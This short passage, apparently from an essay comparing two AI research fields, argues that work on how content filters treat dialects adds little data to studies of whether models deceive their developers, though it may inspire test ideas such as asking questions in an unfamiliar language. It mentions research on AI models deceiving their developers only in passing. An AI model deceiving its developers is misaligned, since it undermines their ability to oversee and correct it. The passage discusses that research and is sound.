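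Much of what the two fields publish also addresses different questions, so reading it would not add observations as the model assumes. A paper on how a filter treats a dialect adds no data to a study of whether models deceive their developers. The researchers running that study might still get an idea for a test from the dialect paper, such as asking the same questions in a language none of them speaks.
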